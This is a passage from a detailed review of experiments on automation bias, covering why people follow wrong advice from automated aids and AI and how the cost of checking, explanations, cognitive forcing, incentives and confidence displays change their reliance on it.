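Some of the contrary evidence comes from her own group. In a 2000 paper, Skitka and her co-authors found only a weak link between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions. But Jovchevski and colleagues point out that the group's earlier work had found that this belief strongly predicted whether people followed computer recommendations that contradicted the available information. All of that information was easy to get, so people needed little vigilance to find it. The group's explanation was that vigilance and effort matter more than belief when the evidence is hard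 to obtain.

This result appears to conflict with part of what the scenarios suggest. If beliefs about computers matter most when the evidence is in plain view, then some people will still follow wrong advice with the evidence in front of them. The two results are compatible if the scenarios removed the influence of belief by telling students how reliable each source was.

Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) tested this with a trust game, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Each player saw a stranger's record of past choices, judged how likely the stranger was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate with them. In one round, some players first received advice labelled as coming from an AI. Among players who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of those without advice cooperated, compared with 44% of those advised to cooperate.

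These players had looked at the evidence and drawn the right kind of conclusion from it, so a failure to look can't explain the change. The change is the clearest sign of discounting in this group of studies. But the players weren't told how accurate the AI was, and some may have reasonably supposed that it knew something they didn't. Whether 44% is too many depends on how good such advice usually is.

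Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect among specialists. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without advice from an AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own independent assessment. They replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38 cases, about 7% of the 560 estimates, and the change improved their answer in the other 29.

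Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as cases of following the aid despite knowing of evidence against it. They consider the objection that unsure experts might reasonably defer to a good system, and reply that trust is miscalibrated when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however confident the person feels. That is a fair definition, but it makes the results depend on how often deferring helped. Switching led to 38 losses and 29 gains, a difference that chance would produce about one time in three. The experts gained nothing overall by switching, but these numbers are weak evidence that they lost much.

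## Studies that record what people looked at before they erred

Skitka could only infer that the students in her simulator had not checked the gauges. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology recorded what people checked by hiding every reading until the person clicked on it. If someone followed wrong advice, the researchers could tell from the clicks whether they had opened the evidence against it.

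### The life-support task

The Berlin group's simulation, AutoCAMS, puts one person in charge of a spacecraft's life support. The system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in range by itself until something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. A red alarm then comes on, and the operator has to identify the fault and order the matching repair. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the operator controls the affected part by hand meanwhile. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and the operator has to keep controlling the part by hand until they order the right one.

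An automated aid displays a diagnosis as soon as the alarm comes on. To check it, the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, and the reading appears for ten seconds. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

Each fault produces its own pattern of readings, so the researchers could list in advance what a person would need to see to confirm or refute each diagnosis. Checking a simple fault takes two readings, and checking a moderately complex one takes three or four. The hardest take two readings and two interventions, because two faults look alike until the operator changes something in the system. By comparing the list with the log, the researchers could calculate the share of the necessary checks that a person made before ordering a repair.

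Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) ran an experiment with this task on 24 participants. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 21% of them followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who did had generally not checked it properly. Participants who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked more.

A second experiment from the same year produced far more errors. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that 74% of 23 students followed a wrong diagnosis. Training may explain part of the difference, since none of these students had encountered a wrong diagnosis before.

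On the first nine faults, when the aid was right every time, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, and those who later followed it opened 49%. About 80% of the errors came after an incomplete check, as Skitka's explanation predicts. In the other 20%, the student had opened every reading needed to prove the aid wrong.

### Eighteen wrong repairs

Manzey and colleagues looked more closely at the errors that followed a full check. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose the faults by hand in a session of four and a half hours and passed a test on them. On another day, 42 of them worked with an aid and 14 without one. The researchers told the 42 that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the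 next one wrong.

Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. When the researchers took the aid away for the last block, the aided students were about as accurate as they had been before they got it, so they had not forgotten how to diagnose faults.

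Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had left out at least one necessary check. The other 11 had opened everything they needed.

The log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, the students who would later err and those who would not spent about the same time. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the students who followed the aid still opened the readings out of routine but had stopped taking in what they said.

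The timing alone can't establish this, partly because the average covers all the students who erred, including those who had checked incompletely. Slowing down may also be a result of noticing a contradiction rather than a cause. A student who discounted the contradiction, seeing it at once but deciding that the aid must be right, would have had no reason to linger. Manzey and colleagues did not think the evidence was conclusive, and ran a second experiment to test it.

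The first experiment is also relevant to the responsibility account, because the 42 aided students used three versions of the aid. The first version gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of what to do, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed. Five of the 14 students using the third version erred, compared with six using the first and seven using the second. If people make less effort as an aid takes over more of the job, the third version should have produced the most errors, but with only 14 students per group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

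Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with contrary results. Pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft did worse after wrong advice if the aid also recommended a response. They often followed the wrong advice even though it contradicted the feel of the aircraft, which they could sense without clicking on anything.

### Stopping the task to ask

In the second experiment, 88 students all used the aid that carried out repairs itself. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how the important readings related to each other. They had told the students to expect five blocks of work so that nobody would expect the simulation to end when it did.

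The answers distinguish two kinds of error that look identical in the log. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report of the same experiment, defines three routes to a commission error. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the table shows how the researchers classified them.

| What the log shows | What the student could report | Route | Students |
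|---|---|---|---|
| At least one necessary reading unopened | Not needed for the classification | Incomplete checking | 6 |
| All necessary readings opened | Could not correctly report what they showed | Looking without seeing | 4 |
| All necessary readings opened | Correctly reported the contradiction | Discounting | 1 |

Three of the four students in the second row said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the reading they had opened was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. The one student who knew about the contradiction could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

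Questioning people immediately is much better than waiting until the end of the session, but the questions still came after the decision. A student who had forgotten the nitrogen reading, which disappeared after ten seconds, might well guess the value that fitted the diagnosis they had just accepted. The pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire after a false alarm may have done something similar. Noticing a contradiction also makes a reading more memorable, so the students who rejected the diagnosis would have had an advantage in the questionnaire.

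Forgetting is still a weaker explanation than failing to take in the reading. A student who understood that the flow was far too low, and chose to disregard it, would probably have remembered it a few seconds later. Anchoring could have contributed, because a student who has just read a diagnosis knows what flow to expect and may see that number instead of the actual one. The questionnaire can't distinguish this from a lapse of attention.

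The larger problem is that there were only 11 errors. The true share due to looking without seeing could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%, and the share due to discounting could be anywhere from almost none to about 41%. The experiment shows that people can open the evidence and fail to take it in, but not how common this is compared with discounting. The evidence is stronger that people err even after a full check. Such errors made up 16 of the 29 in Manzey and colleagues' two experiments, but only about a fifth in the earlier experiment by Bahner and colleagues.

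The participants were also all engineering students, with hours of experience with the aid rather than the years a professional would have. They had just received a warning to check, and clicking on readings was part of the laboratory task. Professionals might check less completely when nobody has just reminded them. But gauges in a cockpit or control room are usually in plain view, and because looking at them takes no effort, people may be more likely to do it without thinking. Either kind of error could be more common outside the laboratory.

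### What saving effort explains

Saving effort is a good explanation for much of what the students did. In the first experiment, they made 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis took two readings to verify, 93.1% when it took three or four, and 91.1% when it also took interventions. On the hardest faults, the students whose aid carried out the repairs made fewer checks than the others, mostly because they skipped the interventions. As the session went on, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened nearly all the essential ones. This seems a sensible way to save effort, because their diagnoses did not get worse while the aid was right.

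Students in all three aided groups reported less workload while they had the aid, especially those whose aid carried out the repairs. Skitka's students had reported no difference, but she had asked how hard they tried, whereas Manzey and colleagues used a standard workload questionnaire.

Some students opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. These errors are harder to explain as attempts to save effort, because the students had already done the work of finding the evidence and should have needed only a moment more to understand it. Manzey and colleagues argue that the errors were lapses of attention, since the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis and the students had the training to see this. They see the results as support for the attention account that Manzey and Parasuraman had set out in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

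A defender of the effort account could reasonably reply that opening a reading and thinking about it take separate effort. The students had to compare readings and remember what each fault looked like, and clicking without comparing would satisfy the instruction to check while saving most of the thought. If so, looking without seeing is itself a way of saving effort. The two accounts differ on whether people could have attended to the readings if they had wanted to, but the experiment did not vary how much they wanted to, for example by paying some students for accuracy. If payment reduced errors among people who opened everything, that would favour the effort account, though a lack of improvement could just mean that the payment was too small.

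These results give little direct support to the authority and responsibility accounts. If the students had given the aid's answer extra weight because they trusted machines, more of them should have been able to report the contradiction that they overruled, but only one could. Excessive trust might still have led some to stop looking or thinking, so the results don't rule out an indirect effect of authority. Nobody asked the students whether they felt responsible for the repairs.

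### What one failure changes

The second experiment also tested whether people become more careful after seeing the aid fail. The aid misdiagnosed the first fault for half of the students. Every student received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed it | 0 of 22 |
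| 20 | 3 of 22 followed it | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Manzey and colleagues report that the difference between 20.4% and 4.5% would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. An exact test, which is safer with counts this small, gives about 5%. The effect is probably real and fits the results of the 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, but its size is very uncertain.

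Among the students who worked for all four blocks, those who had seen the aid fail early made 97.4% of the necessary checks on later faults, against 92.0% for the others. Every student had been warned that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail seems to have taught something that the warning did not.

The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure, then returned to about its starting level over the next 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking stayed nearly complete throughout. If they had checked only because they distrusted the aid, they should have checked less as their trust returned. The effort account can explain why they kept checking if the failure convinced them that checking was worth the effort, and the attention account can explain it if the failure changed their routine.

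Students did not become more careless after a long run of correct diagnoses. Among those with no earlier failure, six of 22 erred after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. This is mildly surprising if experienced pilots err because reliable alerts have formed a habit. But the longest run lasted two hours, so the result is weak evidence about habits formed over years.

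People may learn something quite specific from a failure. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, half of the students experienced missed alarms during training, meaning faults that the aid didn't warn them about. Afterwards, they opened about 19 readings a minute when the aid reported no fault, compared with 14 for the students who had only been told that failures were possible. At the next missed alarm, 18% of them made an omission error, compared with 80% of the others. But they were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis.

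The two groups did about equally well at a second missed alarm (18% and 22%), perhaps because everyone had experienced one by then. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier study from their research group with the reverse result, in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor more when the aid was silent.

This may help explain why, in Skitka's training experiment, teaching students about the bias reduced wrong actions but had no significant effect on missed problems. The two errors can respond to different lessons even if they share a cause, because people seem to check the particular function that has let them down. This counts against the broadest form of the authority account, since a student who lost faith in the machine as a whole would have checked its diagnoses more carefully too.

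The students who caught the first missed alarm had not monitored significantly more than those who failed to catch it. The samples were small, but the result suggests that counting how many readings people open may not measure what makes them notice a fault.

### Where the eyes went

A click to open a reading shows only that the reading was available. Eye tracking records where people looked, which matters most when the evidence is always in view. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots in a simulator looked at the indicator that showed their flight computer's mode and still made errors about the mode.

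People can look at something and fail to notice it even without an automated aid. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (2025) divides radiologists' perceptual errors into those where the reader never examines the affected area and those where the reader examines it but fails to recognise the disease. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained an image of a gorilla 48 times larger than an average nodule, and about 83% of them missed it. However, the radiologists had no reason to expect a gorilla, while the Berlin students were opening readings specifically to see whether they fitted a diagnosis. If an aid makes people miss evidence that they have gone to check, its effect is more than an ordinary lapse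 of this kind.

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tracked the eyes of 56 medical students and doctors as they judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each person saw 24 images, each with a recommendation said to come from an AI, and six of the recommendations were wrong. Half of the participants could also open a card with instructions on which parts of the image to check.

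Participants looked at the image for longer, and switched more often between it and the recommendation, when the recommendation was wrong. On those images they switched 6.04 times on average without the card and 8.52 times with it. Yet they rejected only 51% of the wrong recommendations without the card and 57% with it, close to the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The study had no group working without recommendations, so we can't tell how many of these errors the advice caused.

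The extra looking does not necessarily count against looking without seeing, because Han and colleagues report averages over everyone, including those who rejected the wrong advice. In the Berlin experiment, students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not slow down, but those who caught the error did, so the average time per reading would have risen there too. Some of the extra looking may also have come from the images themselves. The same six images carried wrong advice for every participant, and the researchers could adjust for difficulty only with a rough rating.

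Their published percentages imply that participants accepted wrong recommendations about 155 times. In about 40 of these cases, roughly a quarter, participants had first zoomed in, inspected part of the image closely or opened the card. That is a smaller share than in the Berlin experiments (16 of 29), but the measure is looser because the whole image was in view and people could study it without clicking. Participants also rejected wrong advice about 110 times without any recorded check.

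Han and colleagues caution that gaze does not show understanding. A person who looked at the image and accepted wrong advice may have missed the sign, seen it but trusted the AI more, or judged an ambiguous image differently. Distinguishing these explanations would take something like the Berlin questionnaire, with people reporting what they saw immediately after deciding.

The 2026 pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* examined software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. It adds little on this point because it had only three radiologists and its main analysis covered only cases where the software's marks were correct.

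*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic setting, in which 38 intensive care doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated ward. They prescribed doses of two drugs for each of six patients with sepsis, before and after seeing a recommendation presented as an AI's. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. When asked whether they would stop the recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones.

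The researchers had usable gaze data for 19 of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 962 fixations, or moments when the eyes hold still, on the AI's screen after unsafe advice and 704 after safe advice. The doctors did not look more at the patient's monitor or chart after unsafe advice, which Festor and colleagues took as a sign that the doctors did not go back to find out why the advice might be wrong.

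These doctors caught the error without reopening the evidence, perhaps because they did not need to. They had examined the patient and chosen a dose minutes earlier, and the unsafe recommendations were extreme enough to stand out against what they already knew. The Berlin students opened the evidence and still missed the error. Where people look after seeing advice is therefore a poor measure of what they have understood.

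Nagendran and colleagues also found no strong link between how much doctors looked and how far they moved their doses towards the advice, but their sample of 19 doctors was too small to detect a weaker one. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in the weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations. If a larger study confirmed that, it would mean that doctors move their doses towards recommendations they would have stopped, as anchoring predicts.

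## Experiments that change the cost of checking

The Berlin experiments did not show whether the students who followed wrong advice would have caught the error if they had been more motivated. One way to find out is to change the effort a check takes, or the consequences of a mistake, and see whether people act differently.

### When a check is worth making

The effort account treats checking as a choice with a price. Checking pays when

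p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the aid is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c is the verification cost, the time and thought needed to find out whether the advice is right.

Suppose a bookkeeper's software suggests a tax category for each invoice. One suggestion in ten is wrong, a check would catch eight errors in ten, and each wrong category costs £50 to correct later. A check then saves 0.1 × 0.8 × £50 = £4 on average. If it takes six minutes and the bookkeeper's time is worth 50p a minute, it costs £3 and is worth making. If the receipts move to a slower system and the check takes 12 minutes, it costs £6. The bookkeeper should then accept the suggestion unchecked, even though the software is no better than before and the bookkeeper doesn't trust it any more.

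The bookkeeper would now accept every wrong suggestion, but this is sensible, because accepting costs £5 an invoice on average, while checking would cost £7 (£6 for the check and £1 for the errors it misses). If the check cost only £3, skipping it would be a bias.

People can also skip a check because they have one of the numbers wrong. A bookkeeper who wrongly believes that the software errs one time in 50 will value a check at 80p, and so won't spend £3 on it. If that belief comes from an inflated view of machines, the authority account explains the error just as well as the effort account does. L would fall if people felt that the software shared the blame, and rise if they had to answer for mistakes. The formula can therefore fit almost any result unless the experimenter fixes or measures the other terms. It also counts only the loss to the person checking, which may be much smaller than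 the loss to a client or patient.

The formula optimistically assumes that a check never does harm. If the bookkeeper wrongly overturns one in 20 correct suggestions, at the same £50 each, that costs 0.9 × 0.05 × £50 = £2.25 an invoice. This reduces the value of a check from £4 to £1.75, so even the six-minute check costs more than it saves.

### Mazes with and without a path

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) make much the same cost-benefit argument in words and test it in five experiments with 731 online participants. Each participant had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully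 would find the mistake.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Without a path, people accepted wrong suggestions much more often on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Drawing the path made no clear difference on either, but on hard mazes (50 by 50) it led people to accept wrong suggestions less often. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that tracing the path takes about as much work as solving an easy maze, but much less than solving a hard one.

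The reported model estimates are probably in log-odds, a scale often used to compare percentages. The drawn path reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 0.16 on easy mazes, 0.92 on medium ones and 1.74 on hard ones. On that scale, a reduction of 1.74 would take someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions without a path down to about 15% with it. The estimates rise with difficulty, as predicted, but the hard and medium ones differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, and the hard and easy ones by about 1.4. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the path helped on hard mazes, but only weak evidence that it helped more on those than on easier ones, and the argument depends on that difference.

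A harder maze takes more effort to check, but it can also leave some people unable to solve it at all. They have nothing better to go on than the suggestion, and may accept it as a last resort.

The second experiment avoids this problem by changing only the explanation. Some people saw the drawn path, and others saw the same path as a list of steps beside the maze ("left, up, right" and so on). The list contains the same information but takes longer to use. People accepted about 1.63 more wrong suggestions with the list than with the drawing on both medium and hard mazes, and the list was no better than having no explanation. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing c alone. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the list group separately and compared it with participants from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to the two formats.

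They then made the errors more obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The effort account predicts this because checking now takes almost no work, but the attention account also predicts it because a blue line is easy to notice.

Varying the pay for correct answers is a better test of whether people can choose to be careful. In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. The estimated drop was 0.93 in log-odds, which would take someone from accepting half of the wrong suggestions to accepting about 28%.

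The formula suggests why. The base pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, and about one suggestion in five was wrong. At one cent a maze, a perfect check is worth a fifth of a cent, which pays for about 0.6 seconds. At 50 cents it is worth ten cents, or 30 seconds. Skipping the check at the lower rate is hardly a bias, and the surprise is that anyone checked at all. (A few participants said that they enjoyed the mazes.)

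The result counts against the idea that overreliance comes only from limits on attention that people can't overcome. It does not rule out attention as part of the cause, since people may attend more closely when money is at stake. It also doesn't show whether payment would help people who open all the evidence and still don't take it in, because Vasconcelos and colleagues did not record who had traced the path. Each participant also worked at both pay rates, so they may have guessed what the experimenters expected.

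The last experiment measured how much money people would give up to save effort. Seventy-six people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation as well for fewer credits. After each choice, the experiment adjusted the lower payment towards the amount at which the person would find the two options equally attractive. People gave up about 19 more credits for an explanation that drew the path than for one that described it in writing. A hundred credits were worth ten cents, so the difference was about two cents a maze.

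This shows that people will pay a little to avoid mental work. It doesn't show that the people who would pay the most also accept the most wrong advice, which would be more direct evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues reasonably conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. Their stronger claim, that people are making a strategic decision to overrely, goes further than their evidence, particularly as they also say that people weigh the costs and benefits subconsciously.

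This account offers a plausible reason why earlier experiments found that explanations don't reduce overreliance. In several of them, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a person answering questions about a passage might have to read an AI's argument that was as demanding as the passage.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, so checking takes less effort by comparison. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forcing interfaces with two ordinary ones and with no AI.

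Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing each time from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates. After exclusions, the analysis covered 199 people, who each used two interfaces.

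| Condition | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion at once, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour match of each replacement |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure |
| On demand (forcing) | The suggestion and explanation only after clicking a button |
| Update (forcing) | The suggestion and explanation after giving an answer, which they could then change |
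| Wait (forcing) | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds |

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the two ordinary interfaces or among the three forcing ones, and they report their main results for each group as a whole. The table shows how well people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Ordinary interfaces | Forcing interfaces |
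|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

This study is one of the clearest demonstrations that wrong advice does harm because it included a group without AI. On the same meals, that group was right about half the time, while people shown a wrong suggestion in an ordinary interface were right 8% of the time. Forcing recovered a little under half of that loss.

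Yet forcing hardly changed accuracy across all the meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary interfaces and about 67% with the forcing ones. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the large gain in accuracy on its wrong suggestions. The simple formula leaves out this harm from checking. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless rejection, and this task counted the two equally.

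The three forcing interfaces also change different things. The update condition can't separate effort from anchoring, because people answer before they see the advice. The wait and on-demand conditions don't ask for an answer first. Comparing the wait condition with the explanation condition comes closest to isolating effort, because participants must wait 30 seconds whether or not they think about the problem, so thinking takes no extra time. The on-demand condition isolates effort less well because people can skip the advice altogether.

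Even the waiting condition does not isolate the effect of extra time, because people see the photograph before the advice. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to use the wait to form a guess, which could then anchor their answer. A cleaner design would show the advice immediately and lock the answer button for 30 seconds. Each condition also had only about 44 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between waiting and answering first.

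There is little direct evidence that forcing worked by making people try harder. Participants rated the task as about equally difficult with the forcing and ordinary interfaces (2.84 and 2.86 on a five-point scale), though they found the forcing systems more complex. These ratings may not capture extra effort, because people who use an idle half-minute to think may not feel that they are working harder.

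"Need for cognition" is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. If people accept wrong advice to avoid thinking, those who like thinking should accept less of it. But with the ordinary interfaces, people high in need for cognition picked the right ingredient 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, and people low in it 9%. Forcing raised these figures to 29% and 26%. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helps people with a high need for cognition more. This holds for getting both ingredients right, which rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, but barely for finding the first one. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that this trait changed how much the drawn path helped on hard mazes.

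The trait may be too crude a measure to predict much about behavior in a 15-minute task. Still, the effort account would have more support if the trait had made a difference.

### Making it harder to reject advice

An interface can also make it more work to disagree with the aid than to agree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. (Scopes are categories of greenhouse gas emissions.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the others also had to supply the right one.

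People who had to supply the right value accepted more false statements, as the effort account predicts, but they also marked fewer true ones as wrong. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other participants, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors.

Beck and colleagues attribute this to people avoiding work, much as survey respondents learn which answers lead to follow-up questions and stop giving them. That probably explains some of the effect, but someone who has found the right number in the table needs only a few seconds to type it in. The requirement adds the most work for people with a vague doubt, who must now either find the right number or drop the objection. Some of those doubts are mistaken, which would explain why needless corrections fell as well.

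Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four with false statements and three with true ones, so for accuracy to rise, the rate of needless corrections must have fallen by more than four-thirds of the rise in the rate of missed errors. Asking for a correction therefore seems to have made people demand more evidence before they disagreed, without making them worse at telling true statements from false ones. The request changes the effort of acting on a check, so it doesn't test the effect of making the check itself easier or harder.

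The extra work of correcting an error may still matter a great deal at work, where rejecting a system's recommendation often means writing a justification. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge a statement and another correct it, to spare the first person that work.

Their experiment had two other manipulations, and neither worked. Half of the participants saw three false statements at the start and the others saw three true ones. This should have changed how often they expected the AI to be wrong, but it made no difference on the later tables. In the Berlin simulation, one early failure seemed to make people more careful, but the alarm in that study stayed red until they found the right repair. Participants in this experiment apparently got no feedback, so only those who noticed the three early errors could learn from them.

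The other manipulation offered a bonus of 75p to the most accurate 10% of participants. It did not improve accuracy. This result may differ from the maze experiment's because the reward was smaller. The bonus was worth 7.5p to the average participant, or less than a penny a table, while the maze experiment paid 50 cents for each correct answer. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had misspelled a number and about 77% of those in which it had taken a number from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. In the formula, q is low for that last group, and a bigger reward does little for someone who can't recognise the mistake after looking for it.

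Attitudes to AI made more difference than either manipulation. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it more favourably accepted more false statements. This fits the authority account, or an effort account in which people who like AI expect fewer errors and so see less reason to check. But the experiment could not assign attitudes, so other differences between participants may explain the result.

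### Showing the aid's confidence

Reporting an aid's confidence could help people decide which advice to check. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg tested this with 56 psychology students who steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. The aid recommended a left or right turn and was wrong on eight of 32 turns. Half of the students also saw its confidence in each recommendation.

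Students who saw the confidence figure followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations, while students who did not see it followed 51.3%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that showing the figure reduced compliance with wrong advice by more than about seven points. It also did not change how often students followed correct advice or how much they trusted the aid.

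This seems to be evidence against the idea that people will check when they know where checking is worthwhile. However, the confidence figures were not very informative.

| Difficulty of the turn | Stated confidence | How often the aid was right | How often students followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64.3% |

The aid was always right on easy turns and wrong on about four in ten hard ones, but its stated confidence differed by only about ten points. A student who took the figures literally would have expected it to be wrong on nearly a quarter of easy turns and a third of hard ones, and so would have had little reason to treat the two differently. The confidence figure also didn't make checking any easier. Students had eight seconds to judge how two moving ships would pass each other, and knowing that the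 aid was 67% confident didn't help them see which turn was safer.

The last column surprised Pharmer and colleagues, who had expected students to rely on the aid more when the problem was harder. In the maze experiments, people accepted more wrong suggestions on bigger mazes. The results probably differ because of what participants could learn about the aid. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy the same on easy and medium mazes and gave no feedback in the main part of the experiment. In the ship task, the aid was worse on hard problems, and students saw a score after every turn. Harder problems therefore gave students a reason to rely on the aid more, because checking took more effort, and a reason to rely on it less, because it was more likely to be wrong. Pharmer and colleagues make a similar argument, and add that students may have been overconfident about their own judgement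 on hard problems.

A simpler form of transparency may have worked better. In their first experiment, with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues explained beforehand that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. Students followed 72% of its correct turn recommendations and 68% of its wrong ones. In an earlier experiment, whose aid ignored those rules, the figures were 66% for turns overall and 85% for wrong recommendations. The experiments used different people and different versions of the aid, so the explanation may not have caused the difference.

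### Other work and too little time

Time pressure, whether on students in a simulator or on pathologists, is as hard to interpret as added work. Under the effort account, both should increase errors because the time spent checking becomes more valuable for other tasks, but both can also use up attention.

The evidence for the effort account is mixed. In the prescribing experiment, more complex cases did not significantly change errors after incorrect support. This counts somewhat against the simplest version of the account, which says that people should lean on support more as their own task gets harder. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and others in which people anchored more on an AI's answer when they had less time. That result fits the effort and anchoring accounts equally well, because adjusting away from an anchor takes time.

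Overload does not always make people follow advice, either. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, note that some overloaded users accept an AI's recommendations while others stop using the AI, and that researchers don't know why. On the cost-benefit view, someone too overloaded to check the advice can either accept it or ignore it and do the job alone, depending on how hard the job is without help. An experimenter who counted only acceptance of wrong advice would miss the people who stopped using the AI.

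Clinicians have suggested a third approach. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians said they had no time to read explanations of an AI's prediction for each patient and asked for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. This request is reasonable under the formula, because good validation gives clinicians a single trustworthy estimate of p. They can use it to judge whether individual checks are worth making at all, but not to identify which patients the tool is wrong about.

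### Whether participants have a reason to check

Most of these experiments used people who lost almost nothing by being wrong. The table shows what they stood to gain from being right.

| Experiment | Basic reward | Extra reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, first three experiments | $4 | None |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, fourth experiment | $4 | 1 or 50 cents for each correct maze |
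| Buçinca and colleagues | $2.50 | $3 for the best performer in each of three batches |
| Beck and colleagues | £1.95 | 75p for the top 10%, offered to half of the participants |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Course credit | None, but students saw their score |

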